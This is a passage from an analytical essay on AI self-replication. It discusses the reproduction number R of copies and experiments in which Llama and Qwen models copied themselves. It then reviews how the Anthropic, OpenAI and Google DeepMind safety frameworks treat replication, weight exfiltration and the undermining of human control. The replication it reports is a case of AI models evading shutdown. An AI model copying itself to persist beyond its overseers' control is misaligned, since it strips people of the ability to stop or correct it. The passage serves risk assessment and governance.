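Thousands of copies would not be enough to support Ladish's conclusion. Min reports the researchers' point that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if working copies existed elsewhere, but that is true of any system with two copies, even one with an R of 0.5. For a system to be practically impossible to stop, its R would have to stay above one after owners, network operators and governments had all responded. No experiment has come close to testing this. Because the test environments were weakly defended, the measured success rates are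 too high for a well-defended company, but this does not show that R is below one everywhere.

Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, described the system to Live Science as "a worm with a planner attached", but he thought the speed at which the leading models had improved from one version to the next was new. That speed seems the best reason to take Ladish's warning seriously, even if the warning was premature for the models he tested.

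### What company safety frameworks test

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Replication used to be prominent in them. Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all included it in their models of how AI could become dangerous, under names such as "model autonomy" and "self-proliferation".

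Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated autonomous replication and adaptation as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned the trigger into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, but had since decided that replication, at the level it first considered, didn't justify the stricter safeguards.

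Anthropic dropped replication from its thresholds when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. That version has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. A replicating agent could fall under the misalignment threshold if it carried out sabotage that made a later catastrophe more likely, but the ability to replicate alone would not be enough.

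OpenAI made a similar change in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It now closely tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, autonomous replication became a research category, a label for emerging risks that OpenAI doesn't yet understand well or can't test properly. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

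Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, with some praising its attention to emerging threats such as replication. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI would worry about replication only if somebody could name a particular harm that followed from it. He thought it was a mistake to defend only against dangers that people can describe in detail. His objection is strongest when the reproduction number is above one, because a population of copies could then persist long enough for its harms to change. The case for focusing on specific harms is stronger below one, since each line of copies ends.

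OpenAI's rules may have changed again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI still applied the existing cyber threshold to Astra in September, and it isn't clear whether a new version was in force by December. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control, among other risks.

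The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* appears to be 3.1, from April 2026. It has thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and a lower-level threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the lower-level threshold if Google can't rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. None of the thresholds concerns replication, though Google notes that its security measures also protect against a model that tries to copy out its own weights.

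None of these published thresholds depends on R or on whether copies can make further copies. Leaving out R is reasonable because it depends on the world's machines and defenders as well as on the model. A company therefore can't measure R before a release, and R could change afterwards even if the model doesn't. Whether copies can replicate is easier to test in a laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* still treats self-replication as a separate risk area, so a framework can include it, although the paper's experiments measure neither later generations nor R.

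A company could, for instance, commit to testing whether second-generation copies succeed as often as the original, and to adding stronger safeguards if they do. For a private model, the safeguards would mainly protect the weights. The developer of an open-weight model would have to run the test before release, because it can't take the weights back afterward.

A model that has copied itself may also come from a company without a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The list includes Meta, which made the Llama models in the Fudan trials, but not Alibaba, whose Qwen models copied themselves in both the Fudan and the Palisade experiments.
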